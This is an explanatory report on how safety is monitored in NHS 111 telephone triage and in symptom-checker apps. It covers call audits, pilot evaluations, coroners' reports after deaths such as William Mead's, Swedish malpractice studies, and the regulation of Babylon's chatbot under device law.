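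A Pathways audit score below 86% counts as a failure, and the auditor then grades the risk. A low-risk failure leads to feedback at the next opportunity. A high-risk failure, which raises doubts about whether the handler should keep taking calls, goes straight to a senior manager. Handlers can listen to the recording and appeal, in which case two other auditors score the call again. An auditor who hears an imminent danger to the patient during a live audit must step in and, if necessary, take over the call.

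Auditors listen to every handler every month, whereas a nursing board generally waits for a complaint. Three calls are a small sample, though. SECAmb defines part-timers as those taking fewer than 200 calls a month, so three audits cover at most 1.5% of a full-time handler's calls. If a handler leaves out something important in one call in five, three randomly chosen calls give about an even chance of catching it in the first month. If she makes a dangerous mistake in one call in 200, a year of audits has about a one in six chance of including such a call. SECAmb also runs months in which auditors pick calls about a single condition, such as chest pain, which should improve the odds of catching mistakes where they matter most.

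Auditors compare the handler's work with the approved way of using the software, so a handler who correctly follows a badly designed pathway will pass. Someone can discover that the pathway is at fault only by finding out what happened to the patient, and this follow-up was the weakest part of the system Durkin examined. Reviewers had to link records from 111, the ambulance service, out-of-hours doctors and hospitals. Providers refused to share identifiable records without the patient's consent, and one major provider had almost stopped doing these reviews. The reviews that continued often concerned complaints, where consent was not a problem, and Durkin concluded that 111 could effectively monitor only "those events which have failed".

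The published performance figures do not fill this gap, because they do not show how many dispositions were right. NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection (provisional)* (2026), for example, reports that in July 2026, 76% of calls were answered within 60 seconds and 11.5% of triaged calls went to the ambulance service. Such figures can reveal an overloaded call centre or a sudden jump in ambulance referrals.

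### What the pilots measured

Before the national launch, NHS 111 ran in four pilot areas: Durham and Darlington, Nottingham, Luton and Lincolnshire. An ambulance service ran one pilot and NHS Direct ran the other three. Turner and colleagues studied the first year, mainly to find out whether 111 moved patients away from ambulances and emergency departments towards less urgent services.

The researchers compared the pilots with three similar areas that did not have 111. The seven areas had a combined population of 3.6 million. For each area, the researchers collected routine data on five services for the two years before the launch and the year after it. In a controlled before-and-after study like this, if ambulance use rises by 5% in a pilot area and 3% in its control area, the researchers attribute the difference to the new service. Comparing the two areas removes the effect of anything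 that happens in both, such as a hard winter.

| Use of other services | Change for every 1,000 calls that 111 triaged |
|---|---|
| Calls to NHS Direct | 193 fewer |
| Ambulance incidents (a crew reaches the scene) | 29 more |
| Calls to the ambulance service | No significant change |
| Emergency department attendances | No significant change |
| Contacts with urgent care, such as walk-in centres | No significant change |

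The team published its results again in *BMJ Open* in 2013, giving the ambulance result as a 2.9% increase. This percentage seems to be extra ambulance incidents as a share of 111's triaged calls, since 29 in 1,000 is also 2.9%. Pulse's *NHS 111 increases demand for urgent care, say researchers* presented it as a rise in emergency activity in the pilot areas, but growth in an area's total ambulance work is a different measure. The pilots answered over 353,000 calls in the year. If they triaged about 80% of these, 111 added roughly 8,000 ambulance incidents.

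The number of calls to the ambulance service, including those from 111, did not change significantly. One possible explanation is that ambulance staff had previously dealt with some calls without sending a vehicle, whereas a 111 handler could dispatch one with no further triage. Routine data cannot show how many of the 8,000 patients needed an ambulance. Some may have had emergencies and would otherwise have stayed at home.

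Total emergency and urgent care activity also rose, by between 4.7% and 12% a month depending on the area. It still rose when the researchers assumed that 111 would eventually take over every call to NHS Direct and to GPs' out-of-hours lines. An easier number to ring may therefore have created some new demand.

The researchers allowed for changes to other local services, but with so few areas they could have missed something else that happened in one of them at the same time. They also made 25 comparisons, five for all the pilots together and 20 for individual areas. When there is no real effect, about one comparison in 20 still reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall in NHS Direct calls is unlikely to be due to chance, since it appeared in three separate areas. The rise in ambulance incidents is less certain because it was significant in only one individual area.

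The study rules out the large shift away from emergency departments that planners had hoped to see in the first year, but a modest benefit remains possible. NHS 111 handled a small part of each area's urgent care that year, which Turner and colleagues call its small "dose". Even if it had kept a fair number of its own callers out of hospital, the fall in attendances might have been too small to detect among all the other patients.

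The evaluation gives very little information about safety. A panel of five clinicians reviewed 54 calls and judged that, overall, they had received the right disposition. This review cannot provide an error rate because the calls were not a random sample. The researchers deliberately included some where a patient's survey answers suggested a problem. The satisfaction surveys cannot provide an error rate either. Of the users who replied, 73% were very satisfied and 19% quite satisfied, but satisfaction with urgent care in the general population did not change.

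Turner and colleagues suggested that the results may have been disappointing because the service was new. New services need time to fix early problems and to become known to the public. But the researchers warned against assuming that more time and more callers would bring the expected benefits. NHS England later used a similar argument to dismiss the findings. According to Pulse, its spokesperson said the data were less relevant to a service that had since changed its specification and reached over 93% of the population.

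### The national launch in spring 2013

The evaluation had little chance to influence the launch. Turner and colleagues completed their final report in August 2012, when 111 was already due to replace NHS Direct, and the service went live in much of the country between January and June 2013.

The evaluation's findings may explain why the government pressed ahead. The pilots ran alongside NHS Direct, so the NHS was paying for two telephone services in the same places. Turner and colleagues estimated that 111 cost the pilot areas an extra £307,000 a month and had a 21% chance of saving money. But they estimated that it would save £2.5 million a month if it replaced NHS Direct nationally and took over all calls to out-of-hours GPs. Local managers also believed that the benefits would come only when national publicity brought in more callers. Anyone who accepted this reasoning would have expected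 further pilots to delay the benefits and to be unable to demonstrate them.

The estimate was a weak basis for a national launch. It ranged from a saving of £12 million a month to an extra cost of £7 million, and it assumed that the same kinds of people would ring 111 after NHS Direct closed.

The immediate problem in spring 2013 was that more people rang than the new call centres could handle, and many centres were short of staff. Some callers waited too long for an assessment or a call-back, and some may have received the wrong disposition. A reorganisation of the whole NHS at the same time made matters worse. These problems had not appeared in the four pilots, which all beat the national standards for abandoned calls and for answering within 30 seconds, but each pilot triaged only 3,000 to 10,000 calls a month.

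Those overseeing the service were overloaded too. Durkin reports that doctors and other professionals sent providers very large numbers of feedback forms. Most complained that the message a GP receives after a patient rings 111 was too long and clinically irrelevant. A report of a missed emergency could easily get lost among them. No local clinical lead was responsible for ensuring that staff identified, reported and investigated serious incidents, and the national team struggled to find 111's incidents in the NHS reporting systems.

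Durkin nevertheless found "a clear indication that the NHS 111 service was safe". His evidence supports only the weaker claim that the known incidents did not reveal widespread harm. When providers cannot trace near misses and the national team cannot easily search for serious incidents, a low incident count may mean either that handlers make few mistakes or that their mistakes are going undetected.

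The service recovered. By the time of his report, around a million people a month were using it, and he described a vast improvement since Easter 2013. NHS England also moved some way back towards using clinicians. Later in 2013, its medical director, Bruce Keogh, called for callers to have more access to clinicians, who would deal with their problems themselves instead of just giving advice.

### Removing the call handler

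NHS 111 Online, launched in 2017, lets people answer Pathways questions themselves on a website or app, which could save call handlers time when it replaces a telephone call. *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service* (Turner, Knowles and colleagues, 2021) looked for this saving by tracking calls before and after the online service began in 18 of the 38 areas that ran 111.

The researchers did not find a fall in telephone calls. For every 1,000 online contacts, triaged calls rose by 1.3% (95% confidence interval −0.4% to 2.9%). Telephone staff noticed no change in their workload. The study had no control areas, so online contacts may have replaced some calls while demand for 111 was growing for other reasons. The researchers calculated that running both services would cost more than running the telephone service alone unless at least 38% of telephone contacts moved online.

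The researchers also surveyed 795 telephone users and 3,728 online users.

| | Telephone | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the service | 71% | 50% |
| Followed all the advice | 88% | 67.5% |
| Contacted no health service in the next seven days | 16% | 31% |

Users chose their own service, so these gaps may partly reflect differences between the two groups. Online users may have had milder problems or been less willing to see a doctor. But a handler can also explain a question, notice that a caller is reluctant and repeat the advice. If the lack of a handler accounts for even part of the gap, the same disposition protects fewer people online than by phone. The survey does not show whether the 31% who contacted nobody were right to stay at home.

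Online users have since received much the same dispositions as callers. The table compares a year of final telephone dispositions (NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26*, 2026) with a month of online dispositions (*eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*).

| Disposition | Telephone, 2025/26 | Online, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 12% | 10% |
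| Emergency department or emergency treatment | 7% | 11% |
| Primary care | 43% | 43% |
| Dental care | 6% | 6% |
| Self-care | 9% | 8% |

The telephone figures include calls that a clinician had already reassessed, and the telephone and online categories may not match exactly. Even so, about a fifth of online sessions ended with advice to seek emergency care, a high share for a website that anyone with a minor complaint can use. Either its users are sicker than expected, or the advice from Pathways is just as cautious without a handler.

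### The service in 2026

NHS England counted 19.9 million calls to NHS 111 in the year to March 2026, about 54,500 a day. Callers waited 54 seconds on average for an answer, and 81% of those surveyed were satisfied. Lay handlers answer calls first, but clinicians also assessed 45% of the triaged calls.

Abandoned calls are a safety concern because callers who hang up before reaching a handler are not assessed with Pathways. In 2022 nearly 3.7 million callers, almost 18%, hung up before speaking to a handler, according to *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*. The official abandonment rate was lower, at 3% in 2025/26, but it excludes people who hang up during the automated menu. Monthly figures from NHS England (2026) show that this rate had risen to 4.6% by June 2026, when the average wait was 81 seconds.

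In London, an AI system now interprets what callers say about their problem before a handler picks up, and routes them to a handler or another service, including online ones. *The Digital Transformation of Integrated Urgent Care in London (NHS 111)* (Lambe, 2026) reports on a randomised test of the message that invites callers to go online. A version that stressed how easy this was raised acceptance, and after London adopted it, the share of eligible callers who accepted rose from 17% to 24%. The new message did not increase the rate at which people rang back within 24 hours. That is mildly reassuring, but the callback rate does not capture people who ignore the online advice and stay at home.

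In July 2026 NHS England announced that it would expand the use of an AI triage tool in the NHS App. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then either directs the patient to a GP, pharmacy, emergency department or self-care, or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. It should reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and every user of the app by April 2028, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) reports that the first of these patients will be in London.

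The evidence so far comes from one GP practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients, where the number of people queuing on the telephone fell by 29%. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* points out that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether they simply moved from the telephone to the app, or whether the practice had less work overall. A shorter queue also does not show how often the tool under-triages. The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026) reports that the Royal College of Nursing's chief nurse, Lynn Woolsey, cautioned that people may be exaggerating how much AI improves productivity.

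As in 2013, a date for national coverage has been set before anyone has published a controlled evaluation. There is still time to do one, because most practices will not have the tool in the first year and could serve as controls, as the three areas without 111 did in the pilots. If NHS England chose at random which practices went first and linked the tool's advice to hospital records, it could find out before April 2028 how many of the people sent to a pharmacy or told to stay at home turned out to need a hospital.

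## The death of William Mead and the investigation of failed calls

William Mead died of sepsis in Cornwall on 14 December 2014, aged 12 months. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. His mother had rung NHS 111 the afternoon before, and a call handler had worked through the NHS Pathways questions, which led to a recommendation of primary care within six hours.

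NHS England led a root cause analysis of the death, an inquiry into the conditions behind an incident, beyond the actions of the individuals involved. It first published the results in January 2016 and released the final version, *Root Cause Analysis Investigation Report* (2016), that May. The panel members came from NHS England and the local commissioning group, which between them commissioned the services under investigation.

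### What each service missed

William had been coughing since September, and GPs saw him six times between 30 September and 12 December. The panel thought three of those visits should have led to more active steps, such as antibiotics, a chest X-ray or a referral. At the last visit, on a Friday afternoon, his temperature was 40°C. The GP did not record the temperature or take William's heart rate, and gave his father general advice to come back if William got worse. The panel concluded that the GP should have sent him to hospital.

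William's mother rang 111 at about four the next afternoon because he was vomiting much more and seemed unusually tired. The handler chose the vomiting pathway, and the call took 14 minutes. South Western Ambulance Service, which ran 111 in the area, later reviewed the recording.

| The handler asked about | His mother's answer | Reviewers' view |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting for every breath | No, but his breathing was slightly more laboured | The handler should have asked more |
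| Being limp or floppy | Not floppy, but limp, and his arm flopped down if lifted | The handler should have asked more |
| Crying for over an hour | 45 minutes, now calmer, "just staring into space" | "No" was acceptable, but the staring might have justified asking a clinician |
| Abdominal pain | No clear yes | "No" was acceptable, though "yes" would have led to primary care within two hours |

Most of the handler's choices were individually defensible, but together the answers suggested that the child might be very ill. Under Pathways, handlers were supposed to recognise a "complex call" and bring in a clinician, and the panel thought this handler should have done so. But handlers had also been trained not to deviate from the script.

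The Pathways software also had gaps. It did not take into account rapid drops in temperature, which can be a sign of sepsis. William's temperature had fallen from 40°C to 35°C in a day, according to BBC News' *William Mead's death 'could have been avoided'*. The software included a question about fevers lasting three days or more, but William's had lasted a day and a half. It also did not consider how a child sounded. William was crying in the background throughout the call, and the panel thought a clinician might have recognised the cry of a child in distress.

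An out-of-hours GP rang back at 6.52 pm. He could not see William's medical records, so he did not know the details of Friday's appointment or how often GPs had seen William that autumn. William was now asleep, so the doctor could not hear him. The GP offered an appointment at a clinic, but when William's mother asked for his professional opinion, he advised letting the boy sleep. She found William not breathing at about 8.30 the next morning.

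### How the investigators found out

The reviewers learned facts from the recording that were not in the handler's notes. The notes described William as in severe pain, although his mother never said so, and did not mention the crying.

The duty to investigate worked less well. A local NHS trust reported the death within ten days, and NHS England asked the GP practice to review its own care. But officials understood that William had died of natural causes and stopped the investigation. They restarted it only after the coroner's public inquest into his death found in June 2015 that earlier diagnosis could probably have saved him. The panel later acknowledged that it would not have found all the causes without the close involvement of William's parents.

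Coroners can also push for changes beyond the case in front of them. *Future Death Reports 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, explains that a coroner who finds a continuing risk of other deaths must report it to anyone who may have the power to act. The recipient of this "report to prevent future deaths" has 56 days to say what it will do and when, or why it proposes to do nothing. The process requires neither proof of negligence nor a lawsuit by the family.

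### What changed in the questions

The panel wanted national bodies to review how well Pathways detected sepsis, set standards for handovers from 111 to out-of-hours doctors, and speed up the sharing of records. It also recommended training handlers to probe unclear answers and giving parents more specific advice about when to seek help again. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 26th January 2016* (2016) records the government's apology in the House of Commons to the family.

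In its response, NHS England (2016) accepted that Pathways needed a review. The Pathways team delayed its next release to add new questions and rules for young children, and began deploying it on 9 May 2016, almost 17 months after William died. Subject to testing, the main new question would go live at every 111 site in England, a correction on a scale that no nursing board or individual call centre could have made.

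It is unclear whether the changes would have helped William. Under one new rule, handlers had to send a baby under one who felt cool, cold or clammy to an emergency department within an hour, even without other symptoms. William was 16 days past his first birthday when his mother rang. For his age group, handlers got a new question about severe illness with cold extremities and better guidance on recognising confusion. Confusion would now lead to primary care within two hours at the latest, and "staring into space" might have counted as confusion. The first changes did not include a question about a falling temperature, though a wider review was still under way.

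### Later deaths

HSJ's *Young children among 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software* counted 11 reports since 2015 in which coroners raised safety concerns about Pathways. Three reports from 2026 show how differently such concerns can turn out.

Theo Tuikubulau, aged three, died of sepsis in Devon in July 2022 after several calls to 999 and 111. His mother said that his lips had turned "a little blue" and that he was fighting for every breath. The local 999 service used the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), a different triage program from Pathways. The coroner's report, *Theo Tuikubulau* (Wiltshire, 2026), found that the mother's description led to the most urgent category of ambulance under MPDS but only the second most urgent under Pathways, which did not ask about blue lips. NHS England acknowledged the difference in September 2025 and promised a review. When the review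 had not happened by January 2026, Wiltshire issued her report. That June, NHS England (2026) confirmed that Theo would have received the top category under MPDS.

This fault was in the script itself, so call audits could not have found it. A second protocol revealed it by producing a different result from the same words.

The second case involved a question that was in the script. In July 2024 the parents of Oliver Shelley, who was 17, rang 999 about vomiting, reduced consciousness and a rash that did not fade under pressure, and said they feared meningitis. The handler could not decide which symptom to treat as the main one, asked colleagues whether there was a meningitis pathway, and eventually promised a call back within 20 minutes. The call came after an hour and 41 minutes. By then his parents had driven him to hospital, where he died that night. Henderson (2026), in *Oliver Shelley*,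 called for a dedicated sepsis algorithm.

NHS England (2026) defended the existing design, saying that more than 100 pathways already contained the question about the rash and that the answers would have led to an ambulance whichever of Oliver's main symptoms the handler had picked. Pathways works from symptoms so that it can detect sepsis even when the caller has never heard of sepsis. But the question about the rash appears only after the handler chooses a main symptom, which Oliver's handler could not do. The ambulance service has since told handlers to involve a clinician earlier when symptoms are multiple or unclear, which is close to what the Mead panel asked for in 2016.

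Muluembet Yohanes died in February 2025, aged 53. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Muluembet Yohanes Prevention of future deaths report* (2026) raises the concern that Pathways had no suitable disposition for pituitary surgery and no prompt to ask about hospital discharge advice. London Ambulance Service wanted the guidance for handlers to mention neurosurgery. NHS England (2026) declined because it could not practically add every operation and condition, but said it would instead review the training on patients with a care plan. A central owner has to refuse some requests, or every call would get longer. It also has to learn of a case before it can respond. The Pathways team formally received this one on 30 July 2026, 17 months after the death and six weeks after the coroner's report.

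### Covid-19 calls without recordings

In 2022 England's national safety investigator (then HSIB, now HSSIB) published *NHS 111's response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic*, an investigation of four men who died of Covid-19 after calling 111 in March and April 2020. The report describes a separate Covid-19 telephone service that the NHS set up in under a week. The service's algorithm did not account for a caller's other illnesses. Callers reached a clinician only if they were so ill that they had stopped all their usual activities.

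Three of the men had diabetes. Most of their calls went to the ordinary 111 service, which was supposed to pass such patients to a clinician, although the families insisted that they had selected the Covid-19 option. Some clinicians rang back, but they also missed warning signs. One asked a patient, whom the investigators call Dr C, whether he ever had to fight for breath. He replied that his breathing was sometimes laboured but he wouldn't call it fighting, which was almost the same answer William Mead's mother had given a handler five years earlier. The clinician recorded "No difficulties in breathing".

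The investigators could analyse that conversation because it had been recorded. For two of the four men, providers had not recorded calls, although their contracts required it. One company had added a telephone extension for social distancing and never set it to record. Another patient's partner remembered three conversations with 111, but the providers could not confirm that all of them had taken place.

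HSIB also asked NHS England how many callers with underlying conditions had received a call back and how many had been told to look after themselves. Some of the data it received were inaccurate, none covered the Covid-19 service, and the lack of data delayed the investigation by several months. BBC News' *Covid vulnerable not always assessed by NHS 111 early in pandemic* quotes an NHS figure of more than two million calls answered in March 2020. Investigators can find a flaw in the algorithm by examining four deaths among so many callers, but they cannot work out from those deaths how many people it harmed.

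HSIB recommended that future contracts require recording and that NHS England review the risks of relying more on telephone triage in an emergency. On the second recommendation, NHS England promised to work with partners to review risks and apply the lessons "where relevant". Outsiders would find it hard to check whether it had done so. HSSIB has since started an investigation involving AI, but it concerns ambient voice technology in hospitals, not advice to the public (HSSIB, *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, 2026).

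### Failures that recur in Sweden

Sweden has studied failed calls more systematically. Nurses on its national line, Swedish Healthcare Direct, use decision software to handle about five million calls a year. Healthcare providers must report serious errors to a national authority, and the line keeps recordings for at least ten years.

*Malpractice claimed calls within the Swedish Healthcare Direct* (Björkman, Engström and colleagues, 2021) compares all malpractice claims about the telephone line from two eight-year periods. The claims are reports of medical errors in a no-fault system, not lawsuits.

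| | 2003–2010 | 2011–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 33 | 35 |
| Patients who died | 13 | 10 |
| Cases with more than one call | 14 | 17 |
| Nurse asked too few questions | 10 | 7 |
| Nurse failed to listen | 12 | 1 |
| Nurse did not follow or use the software | 7 | 18 |

Nurses may have become better listeners, but the investigators also changed. A national board investigated each error until 2011, when healthcare providers took over. A provider may find it easier to conclude that its own nurse ignored the software than that the software was wrong. Remedies also shifted towards the nurses. Providers revised guidelines or software in 13 cases in the first period but five in the second, while the number of cases in which they had nurses listen to their own calls rose from zero to 16.

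*A comparison of calls subjected to a malpractice claim versus ‘normal calls’* (Ernesäter, Engström and colleagues, 2014) matched 26 calls that led to claims with 26 normal calls by the patient's age, sex and main symptom. Open medical questions, such as asking a caller to describe the pain, made up 9.6% of what nurses said in the normal calls and 2.6% in the calls that led to claims. Callers in the normal calls also gave more medical information. Both groups of calls lasted between five and six minutes on average, so asking more open questions did not seem to make calls longer.

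This is useful evidence for training, but it doesn't prove that closed questions caused the errors. A nurse who has already decided that a problem is minor may stop asking questions. The researchers also had no access to the database, so call centre managers picked the normal calls and might have avoided awkward ones.

Repeat callers appear in more than four in ten of the Swedish cases and in many of the English ones. Sebastian Hibberd died in Plymouth in October 2015 after his family had repeatedly rung 111 and his GP, according to 7BR, a set of barristers' chambers. A second call can mean that the patient is getting worse or that the first advice was wrong. *Malpractice claims regarding calls to Swedish telephone advice nursing*, the study of the first 33 claims, concluded that nurses need to reassess people who call again. A triager who cannot see the earlier contacts must rely on the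 caller to mention them. The Mead panel recommended sharing records, but in 2026 the coroner in *Mark Simpson* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary) was still concerned that GPs might not learn of a patient's call to 111 about chest pain.

Detecting less serious errors also depends on somebody else noticing them. The University of Gävle's *Telenursing in Sweden* summarises a study of 426 incident reports. The reports that the nurse line sent to other providers were most often about access to care, while those it received were most often about its own incorrect assessments. A doctor who later examines the patient is well placed to spot under-triage, but only if the doctor knows that the patient rang the line and what the nurse advised.

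### Hindsight and missing denominators

Investigators who know that a child died will hear warnings in a recording that they might otherwise have missed. The Mead panel thought most GPs would have judged William's symptoms as the out-of-hours doctor did, but it still listed the doctor's call as a missed opportunity. It also argued that the doctor would have heard William crying if the 111 call had led to a two-hour disposition. Two hours from the end of that call was about 6.15 pm, some 40 minutes before the doctor rang, and nobody established whether William was still awake then. The panel admitted in its analysis that this "can only be surmised", but treated it as settled in its conclusions. Reviewers could guard against hindsight by listening to a fatal call mixed in with similar ones, without knowing the patients' outcomes.

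Judging a proposed fix also requires looking at similar calls. Many toddlers vomit, cough and go limp with tiredness, but the Mead panel did not count how many callers that winter described a child like William who recovered. Without that number, nobody can tell how many extra children a new triage question will send to hospital for each case of sepsis it finds.

Malpractice claims also do not measure how often triage fails. Sweden's 35 claims over eight years come to fewer than one per million calls, but Björkman and colleagues cite an estimate that Swedish providers report less than 10% of medical errors. In Copenhagen, Gamst-Jensen and colleagues looked for failures without relying on complaints, by matching the out-of-hours line's 2014 records with those of the emergency number and hospitals. Of roughly 375,000 calls that ended in self-care or a referral to a GP, 327 met their test for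 potential under-triage after exclusions, or about one in 1,100. This is a much looser standard than a malpractice claim, but they found more than nine times as many cases on one regional line in a year as were reported in all of Sweden in eight. They could then study what callers and triagers had said to each other.

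## Babylon and the symptom checkers under British and European device law

Symptom checkers have no nurse or call handler to oversee, so regulators have to control them mainly through medical device law. In Britain, a maker could satisfy much of that law by declaring that its own product complied. For years, the public learned how well these products worked mostly from outsiders who tested them with invented cases.

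### What the early tests found

The best-known test is *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015), an audit in the *BMJ*. The researchers ran 45 patient vignettes through 23 symptom checkers, although not every checker gave both a diagnosis and triage advice. The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of tests. Their triage advice was correct more often, but its accuracy depended heavily on how ill the patient in the vignette was.

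| What the patient needed | Correct disposition |
|---|---|
| Emergency care | 80% |
| A doctor, but not as an emergency | 55% |
| Self-care | 33% |
| All cases | 57% |

The checkers under-triaged one in five emergency cases and over-triaged two-thirds of the self-care cases, sending them to a doctor or hospital. Individual checkers triaged between 33% and 78% of all cases correctly.

Each row of the table contained 15 vignettes, so emergencies made up a far larger share of the test than they would of visits to a public website. If 5% of real users had an emergency, 45% needed a doctor less urgently and 50% could look after themselves, the same performance in each group would give an overall accuracy of about 45%, down from 57%. The checkers would advise a third of all users to seek care they didn't need, and would miss an emergency in one user in 100.

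In 2020, another team put the same vignettes through 22 checkers. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2022) reported a median accuracy of 55.8%, compared with 59.1% in 2015. The mix of errors changed more than the accuracy did. Over-triage errors outnumbered under-triage errors by almost three to one in 2015, but the two were about equally common in 2020, when the checkers missed more than 40% of the emergencies. Part of the shift may reflect which products were on the market in each year. But if makers also made their products less cautious, they changed the balance between missed emergencies and needless journeys without needing any outside body's agreement. A separate group of clinicians would review a similar change to NHS Pathways.

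In 2022 there was still little research on symptom checkers to review. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) included ten studies, half of them with real patients. The correct diagnosis was listed first in 19% to 37.9% of cases, and triage was correct in 48.8% to 90.1%. Different checkers often gave different answers for the same symptoms, so neither "accurate" nor "dangerous" described them well as a group. Users needed information about the current version of a particular product, which they could rarely find.

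*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople for self-triage decisions* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) later reviewed 19 studies and found accuracy of 11.5% to 90% for symptom checkers, 57.8% to 76% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. The best checkers were more accurate than every language model in the review, while the worst were far less accurate than laypeople. But the models in those studies are now several generations old, and researchers have since tested ChatGPT Health directly. The figures for laypeople are less dated, and they show that a tool can be wrong in a third of cases and still improve on what its users would have decided alone.

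### Babylon's examination result

Babylon, a London company founded in 2013, had an app that combined video appointments with a triage chatbot. The chatbot asked about symptoms and used a probabilistic model of diseases and risk factors, not a large language model, to suggest possible conditions and a disposition. From 2017, patients could register with GP at Hand, an NHS practice that saw people through Babylon's app, and some Londoners could try the chatbot instead of ringing 111.

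In June 2018 Babylon announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions from the examination that British doctors take to become GPs. The average pass mark over the previous five years was 72%. The comparison was weak evidence for Babylon's claim that the software could match doctors. A pass mark is the lowest acceptable score, not a typical doctor's score. It also applies to the whole examination, whereas Babylon had picked questions that tested diagnosis, partly from published preparation materials. And an examination question supplies the relevant facts, which a remote triager has to get from the patient.

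Babylon's paper *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors for the purpose of triage and diagnosis* (Razzaki and colleagues, 2018) compared the system with seven doctors on vignettes. It reported that the system diagnosed about as accurately as the doctors and gave safer triage advice on average.

Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) criticised the paper in a *Lancet* comment, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*. Doctors had typed the cases into the system, although it was intended for laypeople. The study included no tests of statistical significance, and one doctor's poor performance had skewed the comparison in Babylon's favour. Babylon had also compared its system with the checkers in the 2015 *BMJ* audit, but it used only 30 of the 45 vignettes, and its staff selected those 30 without blinding. Fraser and colleagues concluded that the study gave no convincing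 evidence that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might do significantly worse.

The most important criticism is about who typed in the cases, because a doctor who enters "sudden central chest pain with sweating" has already done much of the triage. Fraser and colleagues wanted makers to test such products in stages, first on vignettes, then with real users under supervision, and then in ordinary use. British law did not require Babylon to test its chatbot this way before offering it to the public.

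In later testing, Babylon did better at triage than at diagnosis. *How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions and urgency advice?* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) tested eight apps on 200 vignettes. Babylon's urgency advice was safe in 95.1% of cases, compared with 97% for GPs, but its top three suggestions included the correct condition in only 32%, compared with about 82% for GPs. Many of the researchers worked for Ada Health, a competitor whose app performed well in the study. The 95.1% figure is also generous, because the test counted advice as safe even if it was one level less urgent than the correct answer.

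### One doctor's reports

From early 2017 a doctor who called himself Dr Murphy posted recordings of Babylon's chatbot on Twitter. He entered the symptoms of serious illnesses and published the answers when they seemed dangerous. In one widely reported pair of tests, he described a smoker of about 60 with sudden chest pain and nausea. The chatbot included a heart attack among the possible causes for a man, but suggested depression or a panic attack for a woman.

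In February 2020, an anonymous critic of Babylon identified himself as David Watkins, a consultant oncologist. Babylon responded with a public statement calling him a troll. The company said that he had run about 2,400 tests, that fewer than 100 of them had raised concerns, and that its clinicians had found 20 genuine errors.

By Babylon's count, the error rate was under 1%, but that figure is a poor measure of the chatbot's safety. Watkins was looking for failures, so his cases were unlike those of ordinary users, and he may have repeated a test to see whether the company had fixed an error. His reports could show that particular errors existed, but not how many users had received bad advice. An individual user could hardly have noticed some of these errors, such as the different answers for men and women, because a woman whose chatbot suggests a panic attack has no reason to run the conversation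 again as a man. Only Babylon had the logs needed to work out how often such answers occurred.

Watkins also complained to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain. In December 2020, when he had been posting for almost four years, the MHRA replied that his concerns were "all valid and ones that we share". TechCrunch's *UK's MHRA says it has 'concerns' about Babylon Health* (2021), which published the correspondence, reported that the regulator had also acknowledged a gap in the law on triage chatbots.

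No other regulator filled the gap. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, could examine Babylon's doctors and its GP practice, but software was the MHRA's responsibility. A patient who went from the chatbot to a video appointment moved from the MHRA's remit to the Commission's in a single visit.

Babylon listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2021 at a value of about $4.2 billion. It was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and in August 2023 its British business went into administration. eMed bought that business and kept GP at Hand open. Babylon failed because of its finances, and device law had little to do with it, so a profitable company with the same chatbot could have kept operating.

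### Why a maker could choose the lowest class

Device law covers software as a medical device, meaning software that has a medical purpose of its own without being part of a machine. Whether a product has a medical purpose depends on the use its maker states for it, called its intended purpose. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* explains that the maker sets this out in the labelling, instructions and promotional material. American law uses the similar idea of "intended use".

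The intended purpose then determines the risk class, from Class I through IIa and IIb to III. For Class I, the manufacturer generally prepares the technical file, declares conformity itself and registers the product with the MHRA. Only the higher classes need an outside check first.

Great Britain still uses classification rules from an older European directive that predates smartphones. Under those rules, diagnostic software is generally Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis" and can otherwise be Class I. Babylon registered its chatbot as Class I and told users that it provided information, not a diagnosis.

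Whether triage software makes a diagnosis is a poor measure of its risk. If an app tells the 55-year-old man with the tight chest that he may be having a heart attack, it has arguably diagnosed him, because an indicative diagnosis may be enough when the user is a layperson. If the app tells him only to go to the emergency department now, it has not named a disease and can more easily stay in Class I. Telling him to stay at home and take an antacid names no disease either, but of the three responses it is the most likely to kill him if he is having a heart attack.

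A medical device's class is almost no guide to how closely it is overseen. NHS Pathways is in Class I, as Babylon's chatbot was, but most of the licence conditions, audits and error reports that apply to Pathways did not apply to the chatbot.

A maker of a Class I device still has legal duties, including post-market surveillance, and the MHRA can act if the product is unsafe, but only once it notices the problem. ABHI, the trade association for Britain's medical technology companies, told the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare that enforcement among self-declared Class I devices had been "especially low-visibility". It also pointed out that traditional enforcement focuses on tangible failures, while software does harm indirectly, through a misleading output or a user's excessive trust. A chatbot that tells someone having a heart attack to go to bed shows no visible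 fault, unlike a broken hip implant.

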